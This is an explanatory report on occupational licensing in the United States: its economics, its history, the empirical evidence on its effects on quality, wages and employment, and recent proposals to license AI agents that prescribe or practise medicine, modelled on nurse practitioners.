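# Occupational licensing as a model for authorizing autonomous AI agents

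## What is occupational licensing, and what could be licensed when the worker is an AI agent?

Occupational licensing requires workers to get a government's permission before doing a particular kind of work. In the United States, the states issue most licenses, including those for physicians, lawyers, electricians and barbers. Doing licensed work without a license is called unauthorized practice and is often a crime. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6 percent of employed Americans hold a license. Licensing rules were written for people, but companies now sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions instead of only answering questions. Some of those tasks belong to licensed occupations. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the same rules can also determine which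 tasks an agent may do unsupervised, meaning that no human reviews the individual case before the agent's decision takes effect.

### How a license works

Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, a survey of the economics of licensing, describes three points at which states apply control: when a person enters the occupation, while the person practices, and after the results of the work are known. Physicians are subject to all three. Before practicing independently, they normally finish four years of medical school, pass a national examination in several parts, and work as hospital residents under senior physicians. Most states grant a full license after one to three years of residency, though many residents stay longer to train in a specialty. Physicians must renew the license every few years, which usually requires some continuing education. If a patient, a hospital or a colleague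 complains, investigators look into the case, and a hearing may follow. The physician can be reprimanded, have conditions placed on the license, or lose it.

A licensing board sets entry standards, interprets what license holders may do, and disciplines them. Members of the occupation usually fill most of its seats. The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, a hostile account from a libertarian think tank, counts more than 1,700 boards in the United States and reports that statutes require such a majority on roughly 85 percent of them.

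A license also carries a scope of practice, which defines what acts its holder may perform, for whom, and with how much independence. For physicians the scope is very wide. American law does not forbid an ophthalmologist to perform heart surgery, as Svorny remarks, but hospitals and insurers would stop it.

A nurse practitioner's scope is narrower than a physician's, and its limits matter more in daily work. Nurse practitioners first qualify as registered nurses, which requires a degree, an examination and a license. They then complete a graduate degree that includes several hundred hours of clinical training, and usually pass a national examination in one field, such as family care. Some states let them diagnose, treat and prescribe on their own authority. Others impose a supervision requirement, a rule that a more qualified person must direct, approve or later review the work. This is often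 a written agreement with a physician, which may last a whole career or only the first few thousand hours. A nursing board generally handles renewal, complaints and discipline, much as happens for physicians.

Supervision can mean prior review, where a physician approves each prescription before the pharmacy fills it, or retrospective review, where the physician reads a sample of charts at the end of the month, after patients have taken the medication. A nurse practitioner who works under the monthly arrangement is unsupervised in the sense people now apply to AI agents.

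*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes licensing from two milder forms of state regulation, registration and certification. Of the three, only licensing makes it illegal for everyone else to do the work. Registration requires workers to tell the state that they are practicing, but they don't need any particular qualification. Under state certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the standard may use a title such as "certified interior designer". Private bodies also issue "certifications", such as those of medical specialists, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the word in that sense.

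### Why require a license at all?

The economic argument for licensing starts with buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed this problem in the used-car market, but it can also arise in clinics. Suppose a careful visit is worth $220 to a patient and costs $200 to provide, while a careless visit is worth $110 and costs $100. If half the practitioners are careless and patients cannot tell which ones, a patient will pay at most the average value, $165. Careful practitioners cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only careless visits remain for sale. Patients and careful practitioners lose the chance to make trades that would have benefited both. In Akerlof's used-car example, the whole market disappears.

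Akerlof lists the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that counter the problem, along with guarantees, brand names and chains. Those alternatives deserve more weight for software than for a solo practitioner, because a large company that sells the same agent to thousands of clinics has a brand to protect and could offer a guarantee. But neither helps much if patients never learn that the agent made the mistake.

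Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that this kind of deterioration is general in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases. A minimum standard is not usually the best possible remedy, and a profession that sets its own will probably set it too high. The state could instead inform buyers by certifying good practitioners, while leaving everyone else free to work. Svorny concludes that poor information alone does not justify licensing over certification.

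The case for licensing therefore depends more on other reasons. One is harm to people who never chose the practitioner. A 2022 draft by Carollo and colleagues gives two examples: unregulated medicine that lets a disease spread, and an incompetent plumber who contaminates the public water supply. In these cases, a certificate protects careful customers but not their neighbors. Another, more paternalistic reason is that some people choose badly even when they have the information.

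Another argument for licensing concerns effort, which patients cannot easily observe. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a license as a minimum training requirement and argues that better-trained professionals are less prone to skimp on quality. Buyers who value quality highly gain at the expense of those who would have settled for less. Where buyers can observe training for themselves, licensing leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. The possibility of losing the license should also discourage skimping, since someone who has given up years of earnings to qualify has a lot to lose from revocation. Svorny lists incentives of this kind among the defenses of licensing. An AI agent has no career at stake, so the argument from revocation applies only if some person or company behind the agent bears the loss.

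The case against licensing is that every entry requirement keeps some people out, which lets those already inside collect rent, or income above what competition would allow, at their customers' expense. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) finds that licensing raises wages and reduces employment, with a net loss on average in the occupations that only some states license.

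### Dent v. West Virginia and the spread of licensing laws

The U.S. Supreme Court clearly established the states' power to license occupations in *Dent v. West Virginia*, decided in January 1889. Frank Dent had practiced medicine in Newburg since 1876. An 1882 state law limited medical practice to graduates of a reputable medical college, people who had practiced in the state continuously for the ten years before March 1881, and people who passed an examination by the State Board of Health. Dent had practiced for only about five years by that March, and the board did not consider the Cincinnati college that gave him his diploma reputable. He kept treating patients, and a court fined him $50.

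In *Dent*, Justice Stephen Field, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that every citizen has a right to follow a lawful calling but upheld the conviction. A state may demand qualifications to protect the public, so long as they relate to the occupation and people can attain them by reasonable study. Field's reason for licensing doctors was close to the one Akerlof gave eighty-one years later: everyone may need a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill." Field added that a state may impose further conditions on people already in practice as medical knowledge advances, which has some bearing on software, since it changes faster than medicine. The constitutional limit in *Dent* protects a person's livelihood. Because an AI agent has no livelihood, any complaint about an arbitrary refusal would have to come from the company that sells it or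 the people who want to use it.

Licensing now covers a much larger share of workers than it did in the mid-twentieth century. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, puts the share at 5 percent in 1960 and 25 percent by 2020. Carollo and colleagues, who coded the laws themselves from 1870 onward, estimate that licensing covered 5 or 6 percent of workers in 1950 and covers somewhat more than 20 percent today. New laws account for much of the rise, but coverage would have reached about 12 percent even if legislatures had passed none after 1950, because occupations that were already licensed grew.

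Licensing laws arose partly to protect the public. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on the consequences of error, the complexity of the tasks and the amount of contact with the public, and found that states licensed the higher-scoring ones more often and, on average, earlier. Competition also mattered, as occupations that faced a larger inflow of immigrant workers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were more likely to become regulated. Organization was another factor. Across nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the probability of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years. West Virginia's physicians took longer. The Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024) describes a founding meeting of the state medical society in April 1867 that drew 22 of the 390 physicians in the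 census. The state passed its licensing law in 1881.

Carollo and colleagues also model why licensing standards end up too strict. Society gains from a stricter training requirement as long as buyers value the added quality more than the training costs the average worker. A professional association instead compares the rise in its members' wages with the cost to those members alone. That cost is usually low, because new laws tend to exempt people already in practice. West Virginia's ten-year rule was one such exemption, and Dent fell about five years short of it. A politician who values both the association's support and the public's welfare will therefore tend to choose a standard that is too strict, even for an occupation where some licensing does good.

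States rarely repeal licensing laws. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data, and many of those repeals, such as those for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the occupation had nearly vanished. States also replaced more than half of their certification and registration policies, which are milder, with licenses. A light register of AI agents, proposed as a modest first step, could likewise become a licensing requirement.

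### Who or what would hold the license?

An AI agent given a goal and access to a clinic's software can read a patient's record, check it against a guideline, write to the patient and send an order to the pharmacy. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which occupational tasks people could hand over to agents, uses the agents publicly available in October 2026 as its reference. These are frontier language models with no physical body. The index puts tasks that a human performs with step-by-step help from AI in a separate category. Without a body, an agent cannot do much of the work that states license, from plumbing to surgery, but prescribing, legal drafting and financial advice do not require one.

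Agents came into use early in software, where licensing is rare. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 6.4 percent of people in computer and mathematical occupations held a license in 2025, compared with 59.8 percent in legal occupations and 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians. An agent that writes code seldom needs anyone's permission, whereas one that renews prescriptions is immediately subject to statutory restrictions.

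A clinic might use an agent to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets without anyone reviewing each renewal. The least disruptive option is to license only the person who uses the agent, which in practice means relying on the physician's existing license. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, considers that sufficient while AI merely assists a professional, but adds that a professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests a stricter version, in which license holders would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for the AI output they sign. But nobody in this clinic reviews or signs the renewals, so the physician's license would cover judgments that the physician never made.

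The clinic itself could hold the license. It is the deployer, the organization that puts the agent to work on real cases. States already license establishments such as hospitals and pharmacies. The deployer chooses which patients the agent deals with, which records it can open and when it must pass a case to a human. It also has an address that inspectors can visit and money to pay a fine. But it may know little about how the system works inside and be unable to fix it.

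Licensing the AI system itself is closest to the human model, because the test and the permitted scope of work would apply to whatever makes the decisions. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that a system that advises people without supervision should need a license in advance, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of a digital counterpart to occupational licensing for agents in law, finance and critical infrastructure. But a company can replace the model inside an agent overnight, so the licensed agent may no longer be the system that was tested, a problem that doesn't arise with a physician. A system also cannot pay damages or be deterred by the threat of suspension, which is why *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* considers entry licensing better suited to AI than professional discipline. Someone with legal standing must therefore answer for the system,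 and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to such a person.

That somebody might be the developer, the company that builds the system. A developer that answers for an agent licensed to renew prescriptions is still in the position of a practitioner, because the license covers a named task, for named patients, on stated conditions. A license to train a powerful model would be different. It would apply before anyone knew whether customers would use the model to write advertisements or to treat patients, and it would naturally address dangers that do not depend on the occupation, such as help with building weapons. A scope of practice has no obvious place in such a license. From here on, this report discusses only permission to perform tasks.

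## Does licensing people make services safer, and what does it cost?

Licensing has saved lives in at least one well-studied case, American midwives in the early twentieth century. Most researchers who study later periods compare strict licensing rules with looser ones, and they usually find higher prices under the strict rules but no clear improvement in quality. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) reports a Mercatus Center tally of nineteen studies. Three found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and twelve had unclear, mixed or neutral results. Both centers favor lighter regulation, and a tally counts weak and strong studies equally and hides large differences in what the researchers compared and which harms they could measure.

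### Midwives and maternal deaths

Around 1900, about 95 percent of American mothers gave birth at home. Doctors attended roughly half of all births, and midwives, many without formal training, attended most of the others. The leading cause of maternal death was puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that birth attendants could carry from one patient to the next on their hands.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when states began to license previously unregulated midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns introduced such laws, at different times. The researchers transcribed annual death counts from Census Bureau volumes and found figures from before and after the law for 18 of those states. They compared the change in maternal deaths after a state passed its law with the change over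 the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. They adjusted for each state's population makeup, rules for physicians, and federal spending on maternal health. They also adjusted for dirty water and dirty milk, using deaths from typhoid and from tuberculosis outside the lungs as proxies.

Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 live births, given an average of about 650 in the data. The effect on midwives' own patients must have been larger, since doctors delivered many of the babies. One estimate is that midwives attended 40 percent of births in the years before the First World War. If that is right, and the laws did not change their share, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 percent.

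Anderson and colleagues found little sign that states licensed midwives just as medical care was improving anyway. Maternal deaths had not started to fall faster in the years before a state passed its law. If doctors and nurses were becoming more careful about infection, deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but licensing had no visible effect on either. Deaths also did not rise in the categories where doctors sometimes hid maternal deaths, such as kidney inflammation. In separate data on 539 cities and towns from 1900 to 1917, the reduction was 6.7 percent after adjusting for local trends, though that estimate is less certain.

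Midwifery licenses were often easy to get. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and their reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, and required no exam. In eight of the 18 states, applicants needed only some basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these light requirements reduced maternal deaths by about 5 percent. States that required graduation from a midwifery school appear to have reduced deaths more, but the difference could be due to chance.

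Instructors taught midwives to keep clean, avoid certain interventions, and recognize when a birth needed a doctor. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 percent and deaths from other causes by about 7 percent, so the midwives had probably learned both to keep clean and to hand over difficult cases in time. Enforcement also seems to have mattered, since the reduction was clear in urban areas, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly, but smaller and statistically uncertain in rural areas.

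The gains were larger in states with relatively large Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives. Mortality among nonwhite infants fell by almost 10 percent. Anderson and colleagues consider the infant results less definitive, because many other campaigns to save infants were under way at the time.

The midwifery study had no data on prices. Census records show a small rise in the number of midwives after licensing, which may be due to chance, but census takers missed many of the women who occasionally helped a neighbor give birth. Licensing may therefore have left some mothers with a worse attendant, or none. But the mortality figures cover every mother in the state, so the estimate already includes any such harm, and deaths still fell overall.

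Doctors' record suggests that a license alone is not enough. Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever and campaigned for the midwife licensing laws. Most states already licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the period found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors came to births from patients with infectious diseases, and they overused forceps. Midwives' licenses came with instruction about what was killing mothers. That instruction might have worked without the license. North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands long before it licensed them in 1935.

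Licensing can also open a market. Kiser examined American births from 1989 to 2021, when more states began licensing midwives who are not nurses. Licensing raised home births by 20 to 30 percent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. It gave women more choice, mainly college-educated women and those with low-risk pregnancies.

### Dentists, home repairs, teachers and accountants

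Because states already licensed dentists, *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared dental health in states with strict and lenient licensing. *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 1997), a summary of the working paper version, describes how the states were graded. In the strictest states, fewer than 80 percent of candidates passed the licensing exam, and the board did not readily accept dentists licensed elsewhere. In the most lenient states, more than 90 percent passed, and the board readily accepted dentists licensed elsewhere. The national average pass rate was about 85 percent.

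The researchers then compared the dental health of young Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with strict licensing rules had no better teeth than the others. But moving from the most lenient rules to the strictest raised the price of dental services by 14 to 16 percent, and dentists in strict states earned about 10 percent more than those in lenient ones.

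Dentists in strict states may still have done better work. Higher prices may have kept some families away, and the harm from missed visits could have canceled out the benefit of better treatment. Either way, the public paid more for the same dental health, so the explanation hardly matters to a legislator. It would matter to someone designing the exam, because a good test could still be worth keeping if another policy brought prices down.

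Home repair is a different market, because customers can often see the result and tell others about it. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large online platform where people post a job and professionals respond. According to JLC, a magazine for the building trade, the data covered more than a million requests in 2015, across hundreds of types of work. Customers could see a professional's reviews and whether the platform had verified a license. Reviews influenced their hiring decisions more than licenses did, and there was some evidence that customers treated a license and good reviews as substitutes.

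Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same kind of work. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied, as measured by ratings or by how readily they used the platform again. Ratings are a reasonable measure of whether a painter turned up and did a neat job, but a poor measure of whether wiring inside a wall will start a fire years later. Preventing fires is a better reason to license electricians than preventing untidy work.

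The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, made nine comparisons of service quality under lighter and heavier licensing requirements. Seven showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists in New York did better than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the requirements are heavier. Customers can notice a bad haircut without a regulator's help. The firm's opposition to licensing is a reason for caution, but its results agree with those of Farronato and colleagues.

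The evidence on teachers is mixed. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju, Kapor and Yu, 2020) uses data from 1991 to 2007, when some states tightened their requirements to screen out weak candidates and others relaxed them to attract strong ones. Either policy could work in theory, because a harder test excludes weak candidates but also takes time and money, which may put off able graduates with other options. The paper measures quality by how selective a teacher's college was. Stricter requirements raised quality at the bottom of the range among secondary-school teachers, with no significant decline in poor districts or those with many minority pupils.

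Attending a selective college doesn't necessarily make someone a good teacher, though. An earlier study by Berger and Toma (1994), which the Institute for Justice lists in its literature review, linked stricter state requirements to lower SAT scores. Public schools charge no fees, so the cost of stricter rules would appear in salaries or unfilled posts rather than in a price parents pay.

Accountants are a simpler case because the change was mainly extra schooling. Many states began to require 150 college credit hours instead of the usual 120 for a degree. According to the same Institute for Justice review, Barrios (2022) found no effect on how quickly accountants were promoted or how long they stayed at a firm. Employers, who see accountants' work every day, apparently did not find those who had studied longer any better.

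### What licensing does to pay and jobs

Licensed workers earn 11 to 18 percent more than unlicensed workers, according to estimates by Kleiner and Krueger that Anderson and colleagues cite. That gap is similar to the one between union and nonunion workers. Some of it could arise because licensed workers are older and better educated on average. To account for this, Kleiner and Soltas compared whole occupations across states with different licensing rules. Dental assistants, for example, need a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Using survey answers from more than 600,000 workers between 2015 and 2018, they estimate that licensing an occupation raises average wages by 15 percent and weekly hours per worker by 3 percent.

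Licensing also reduces the number of people doing the work, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. Kleiner and Soltas estimated it at 29 percent, and most of their other checks gave figures between 18 and 32 percent. But when they compared only similar occupations within the same state, the estimate fell to 8 percent and they could no longer rule out zero. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of state borders and estimated a reduction of 17 to 27 percent.

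The employment losses vary by age and by how often workers change occupations. Employment of people aged 25 or younger fell by 48 percent in the main comparison, mostly because training delayed their start. Licensing halved employment among workers in the groups that change occupations most often and had almost no effect in the groups that change least. This makes sense, because a license is worth less to someone who may leave the occupation or the state within a few years.

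Recent work has mostly added detail to these cost estimates. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* (Mercatus Center) uses data on state rules from 2017 to 2022. It finds that a 10 percent increase in restrictions raised hourly wages by 3.3 percent and reduced employment by 4.4 percent, with the effects concentrated in low-wage jobs. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) links licensing to the widening of earnings inequality between 1983 and 2019. Over that period, the pay advantage from a license fell for women relative to men, and for workers without a college education relative to graduates.

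Licensing can also make it harder for people to change jobs when technology displaces them. The R Street Institute cites research on industrial robots that found reducing licensing requirements could offset more than 90 percent of the damage automation did to workers' chances of moving to a higher income. Factory robots displaced different workers than AI agents might, so the figure may not apply to AI agents, but a laid-off paralegal who wants to become a dental assistant faces a licensing barrier in Minnesota.

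In medicine, the shortage affects patients directly. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) reports 2.7 physicians per 1,000 people in the United States, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. There are 2.3 applicants for each place in American MD programs. Meanwhile, the number of Americans over 64 grew by 140 percent between 1980 and 2025. Licensing laws don't set the number of training places, but they require every physician to complete training, so a shortage of places limits the number of physicians.

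States can remove some barriers without lowering the standard. Jacobsen (2025), in *Deregulate Medical Licensing*, describes a study by Oh and Kleiner that found that access to care improved and patients had fewer problems with its cost when states began to recognize each other's physician licenses. Jacobsen writes for a group that wants to abolish licensing, but this reform kept the examinations and training and removed only the need to apply again in each state.

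Comparisons between countries are much less informative. In *Freeing Workers to Work*, a Cato Institute article, Miron (2026) cites research showing that countries with more licensing tend to have lower output per person and weaker governance. But the passages Miron quotes also allow for causation in the other direction, with poor countries that have weak institutions adopting more licensing in the hope of improving quality. Miron adds that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. That is roughly right for dentists and home repairs, but the midwifery laws are a clear exception.

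### Is the improvement worth the price?

A license that raises both quality and prices could leave people better or worse off. Finding out which normally requires measuring quality and putting a value on it. Kleiner and Soltas avoided this by looking at how workers and customers respond to licensing.

Suppose a state starts requiring opticians, who fit and sell glasses, to train for a year. A person considering the job will compare the higher wage with the year of lost earnings. If the wage more than makes up for the lost year, more people will want to become opticians, and if it doesn't, fewer will. The change in employment therefore shows whether the requirement made the job more or less attractive to workers.

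Customers face a similar comparison, because they pay more but may also value a trained optician more. If the training is worth more to them than the price increase, glasses are better value than before, and customers will spend more on opticians' services in total. If it is worth less, they will spend less, provided they can switch fairly easily to something else. In the model, all spending on a service goes to the people who provide it, so the researchers can measure that spending by the occupation's total pay, which is wages times hours times the number of workers.

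These two responses combine into an approximate formula:

change in surplus = (change in employment ÷ σ) + 1.2 × (change in total pay ÷ (ε − 1))

All the changes are proportional. "Surplus" means the total gain to workers and customers from having the occupation, compared with banning it. The number σ measures how readily workers move between occupations when pay changes. If people have strong preferences about their work, σ is low, and even a small fall in employment means a large loss for them. The number ε measures how readily customers switch to other services. The factor of 1.2 accounts for people working longer hours when wages rise.

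Kleiner and Soltas take σ and ε from earlier research and set both at 3 in their main estimate. Workers lose 8.1 percent of the surplus and consumers lose 3.5 percent, about 12 percent in total. That total corresponds to a fall in employment of about 24 percent, close to the 25 percent they find with other data and methods. Using their headline employment figure of 29 percent in the formula would give a larger loss. Across the other values they try for σ and ε, the total loss ranges from about 8 to 22 percent, though some of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero.

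Workers bear about 70 percent of the loss. Training and other entry requirements delay their careers by about 1.4 years on average, which costs them around 11 percent of lifetime income. Higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of that. New laws tend to exempt people already practicing, so this loss falls on those who enter later.

Consumers come closer to breaking even. Prices rise by about 15 percent and consumers value the improvement at about 12 percent, which leaves a net increase of about 3 percent, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Customers seem to get something for their money, which fits poorly with the view that licensing is purely a way to raise incomes.

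Kleiner and Soltas excluded occupations that every state licenses, including physicians and lawyers, because there is no unlicensed state to compare them with. They found that customers value a license more in occupations that more states license. If this pattern continued to universal licensing, a license would raise what customers are willing to pay by about 50 percent, easily enough to justify the cost. But this extrapolates beyond the data, and occupations with similar licensing rates differed greatly.

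The method is also accurate only if customers know what the training is worth, and it ignores effects on everyone else. These are serious limitations in medicine, where the usual argument for licensing is that patients cannot judge this for themselves. The method will overstate a license's value if patients trust the license too much and understate it if they underrate the training. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that licensing would break even only if each year of training benefited non-customers about as much as it benefits customers. They consider that implausible for the occupations they studied. It is more plausible for doctors who prescribe antibiotics, because careless prescribing breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

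### Why the studies could miss important benefits

Very few researchers have been able to compare licensing with no licensing. The dentists in the lenient states had still graduated from dental school and passed an exam. If most of the safety comes from those basic requirements, comparing states with different pass rates will not reveal it. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about modern health care, where changing one occupation's rules alters only a small part of a system full of licensed specialists. They call it an open question whether licensing doctors and dentists improves health.

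Direct evidence on early physician licensing is limited. Law and Kim (2005), whose work Anderson and colleagues review, found that states with stricter rules for physicians had fewer maternal deaths. But they had data for only two years, 1920 and 1930, and other changes in those states could explain the result.

Rare harms are difficult to study even with good records. Suppose careless work causes one serious injury in every 10,000 jobs, and licensing cuts that to one in 20,000. A researcher would need about 470,000 licensed jobs and as many unlicensed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With a few thousand of each, the researcher would most likely find "no significant effect", even though licensing halves the risk. The midwifery study could detect an effect because about one mother in 150 died in childbirth and the death records covered entire states for decades.

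Some data also leave out people harmed by going without a service. A customer survey, for example, misses people who found an electrician too expensive and did the wiring themselves. This omission makes licensing look better than it should, whereas the difficulty of detecting rare injuries makes it look worse. Counts of deaths or injuries across a whole population correct the omission, but few studies outside health care have them.

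Finally, states do not license occupations at random. Carollo and colleagues found that a new professional association makes regulation more likely. An association may form when an occupation is already growing or becoming more skilled, and anyone who simply compared outcomes before and after licensing would then mistake improvements that were coming anyway for effects of the license. The midwifery study checked for earlier trends, but Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that they do not fully understand why states differ in which occupations they license.

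### When does licensing improve quality?

The midwifery laws had advantages that later laws usually lacked. Many midwives had no training, so a few lessons could make a large difference, and simple precautions prevented some deaths. By contrast, a dental candidate who narrowly fails a strict state's exam has already been through years of dental school, so excluding that person may do little to improve patients' dental health.

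Mothers also could not judge who was safe. A midwife or doctor who lost several patients might have been unlucky, and nobody could see the bacteria. Middle- and upper-class women increasingly chose doctors because they believed them more competent, but trained midwives had the better record at the time, so many women who relied on reputation put themselves in greater danger.

Reputation works much better for a kitchen renovation. The customer sees most of the result soon after the work ends, the same company does many similar jobs, and reviews reach the next customer quickly. A license therefore adds little to what customers learn from ratings. But the findings from the home-repair platform are averages over hundreds of types of work, so licensing could still help in the few where a mistake is dangerous and hard to see.

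A patient can easily tell whether a prescription renewal arrived on time, but usually not whether someone should have checked kidney function first. Any damage may appear years later and never be connected with the renewal. Patients would give good ratings to any service that was quick and polite, so ratings would reward speed without reflecting the mistakes that matter most. Whether a license would reduce those mistakes depends partly on how good current practice is. If rushed clinics already renew prescriptions with little checking, even a basic standard could help, as it did with midwives, but a stricter standard might only add to the cost if errors are already very rare.

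### Which of these costs would apply to AI agents?

The largest cost of licensing in Kleiner and Soltas's analysis is years of schooling, which would mostly disappear for AI agents. A developer can prepare and test an agent once and then run thousands of copies, whereas every new optician has to be trained. Nobody would spend 1.4 years qualifying, or lose that investment by moving to another state or changing careers. Workers bore about 70 percent of the estimated loss for reasons like these, so the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to what licensing agents would cost.

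Compliance would still cost money, but the burden would depend on the developer's size. Suppose approval costs a developer $5 million. A company whose agent handles 10 million renewals would have to recover 50 cents on each one. A small company with 50,000 renewals would have to recover $100 on each, and would probably never apply. A licensing fee or test that seems minor to a large developer can therefore keep out most of its potential competitors. The cost would also recur if regulators required a new test whenever the developer replaced the underlying model, whereas a dentist normally takes the entry examination once.

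Applying separately in every state would multiply the expense. Experience with physicians suggests that states could avoid much of that expense by recognizing each other's approvals, without weakening the test. Fifty examinations would be even less necessary for an agent than for a physician, since the same software can run in every state. Some local checks would still be needed because prescribing laws differ between states.

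Limiting the number of companies that offer AI agents could keep prices high without limiting supply. When licensing reduces the number of dentists, it also reduces appointments, because each dentist has only so many hours. A licensed agent can take on more patients as long as its developer pays for more computing power, so even two approved companies could serve the whole country. But with no other competition, they might charge far more than the service costs them. If the alternative is a $60 clinic visit, they could charge $50 for a renewal that costs them $1. Patients would be slightly better off than before, but most of the savings would go to the companies as rent.

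High prices or slow approvals could also affect safety. People who cannot afford the licensed service may put off treatment or ask a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested for the task. Anderson and colleagues included the equivalent risk in midwifery because they counted every maternal death in a state, whoever attended the birth. If a state licensed an agent and counted only errors among the agent's users, it would miss harm to patients who went elsewhere.

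## What licenses for AI agents have been proposed?

The most detailed proposals for licensing AI agents come from medicine. Since January 2025, two groups of academics, a conservative think tank and a member of Congress have each put one forward. The proposals differ on who should hold the license, who should grant it, and how much evidence is needed before an agent treats patients on its own. Proposals for general-purpose agents mostly concern what an agent may do without a human, whatever the occupation.

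### Why not rely on device approval?

The Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools that way, mostly for narrow tasks such as identifying high-risk lung lesions. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, an opinion article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), argues that licensing would suit general-purpose models better.

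*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes why proponents of licensing think medical device rules fit generative AI poorly. Device review relies on a product staying much the same after approval, but developers keep updating generative models. It also relies on the product having a narrow purpose that can be stated on a label in advance, and a model that can read a scan, choose a dose and counsel a patient has too many possible uses to list. Device rules hold one manufacturer responsible for the product, but with generative AI, one company may build the model, another may adapt it for clinics, and others may add plug-ins.

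Many AI products avoid FDA review because a 2016 law exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decisions. According to Medscape's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?*, developers classify nearly all AI platforms as this kind of software. An agent that renews prescriptions unsupervised would be hard to classify this way, because no clinician makes the decision.

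### A license modeled on the nurse practitioner's

Bressman and colleagues take physician assistants and nurse practitioners as their precedent because both often work under supervision. A developer would apply for a "core license" for its base model, the general model underneath a product, and name the tasks the model should be able to do, such as explaining laboratory results or choosing antibiotic doses. The model would have to pass what the article calls AI national board examinations in those tasks, then go through a "residency", a supervised pilot in health systems accredited for the purpose.

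Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has reprinted the article's comparison of human and AI licensing, including the later stages. The license would specify what the model may do, for which patients, and with how much independence. It would also come with guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function. For example, it might let the model explain routine results to adults by itself but require a physician to approve every antibiotic dose for a child.

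Each health system would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow on its own premises. Its AI governance committee would track the model's local results and could switch it off if they fell below a threshold. Hospitals already restrict physicians in the same way. But this safeguard works only when patients use the model through a hospital or clinic, so it would not protect someone who renews a prescription at home through the developer's own app.

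Once licensed, the model would undergo updated tests every year, and the licensing board would review data on its clinical performance and handle complaints. The board could put a model on probation, demand a software patch, or suspend or revoke the license. It would also keep a public database of models it had disciplined.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the licensing system. As an alternative, they propose using existing bodies. The FDA would assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply in fifty states. State medical boards would handle discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent. This alternative would be easier to set up, but state boards would have to judge complaints about software that another agency had tested.

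A license for the base model would not by itself solve the problem of several companies sharing responsibility for one product. If a second company adapts a licensed model for clinics, the adapted version may behave differently from the one that passed the exams. The second company would also need approval, because the original license would provide little information about the version patients use.

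The article concedes that letting AI practice independently "may still be a stretch." Models would gain independence in lower-risk functions first.

### What the journal's editorial objected to

In the accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and are broadly sympathetic to it. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, but they accept the comparison between generative models and people because these models make mistakes that resemble human gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgment.

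They expect that licensing would still leave a need for some central regulation, because someone has to evaluate a model's particular dangers before any patient encounters it. Bressman and colleagues largely agree, and keeping the FDA in charge of assessment before release would address this concern.

Under the editorial's proposal, clinicians and institutions would be liable for the AI's mistakes in closely supervised functions, and developers would be liable for its mistakes in more independent ones. This is a sensible starting point, though many real cases would involve errors by both sides.

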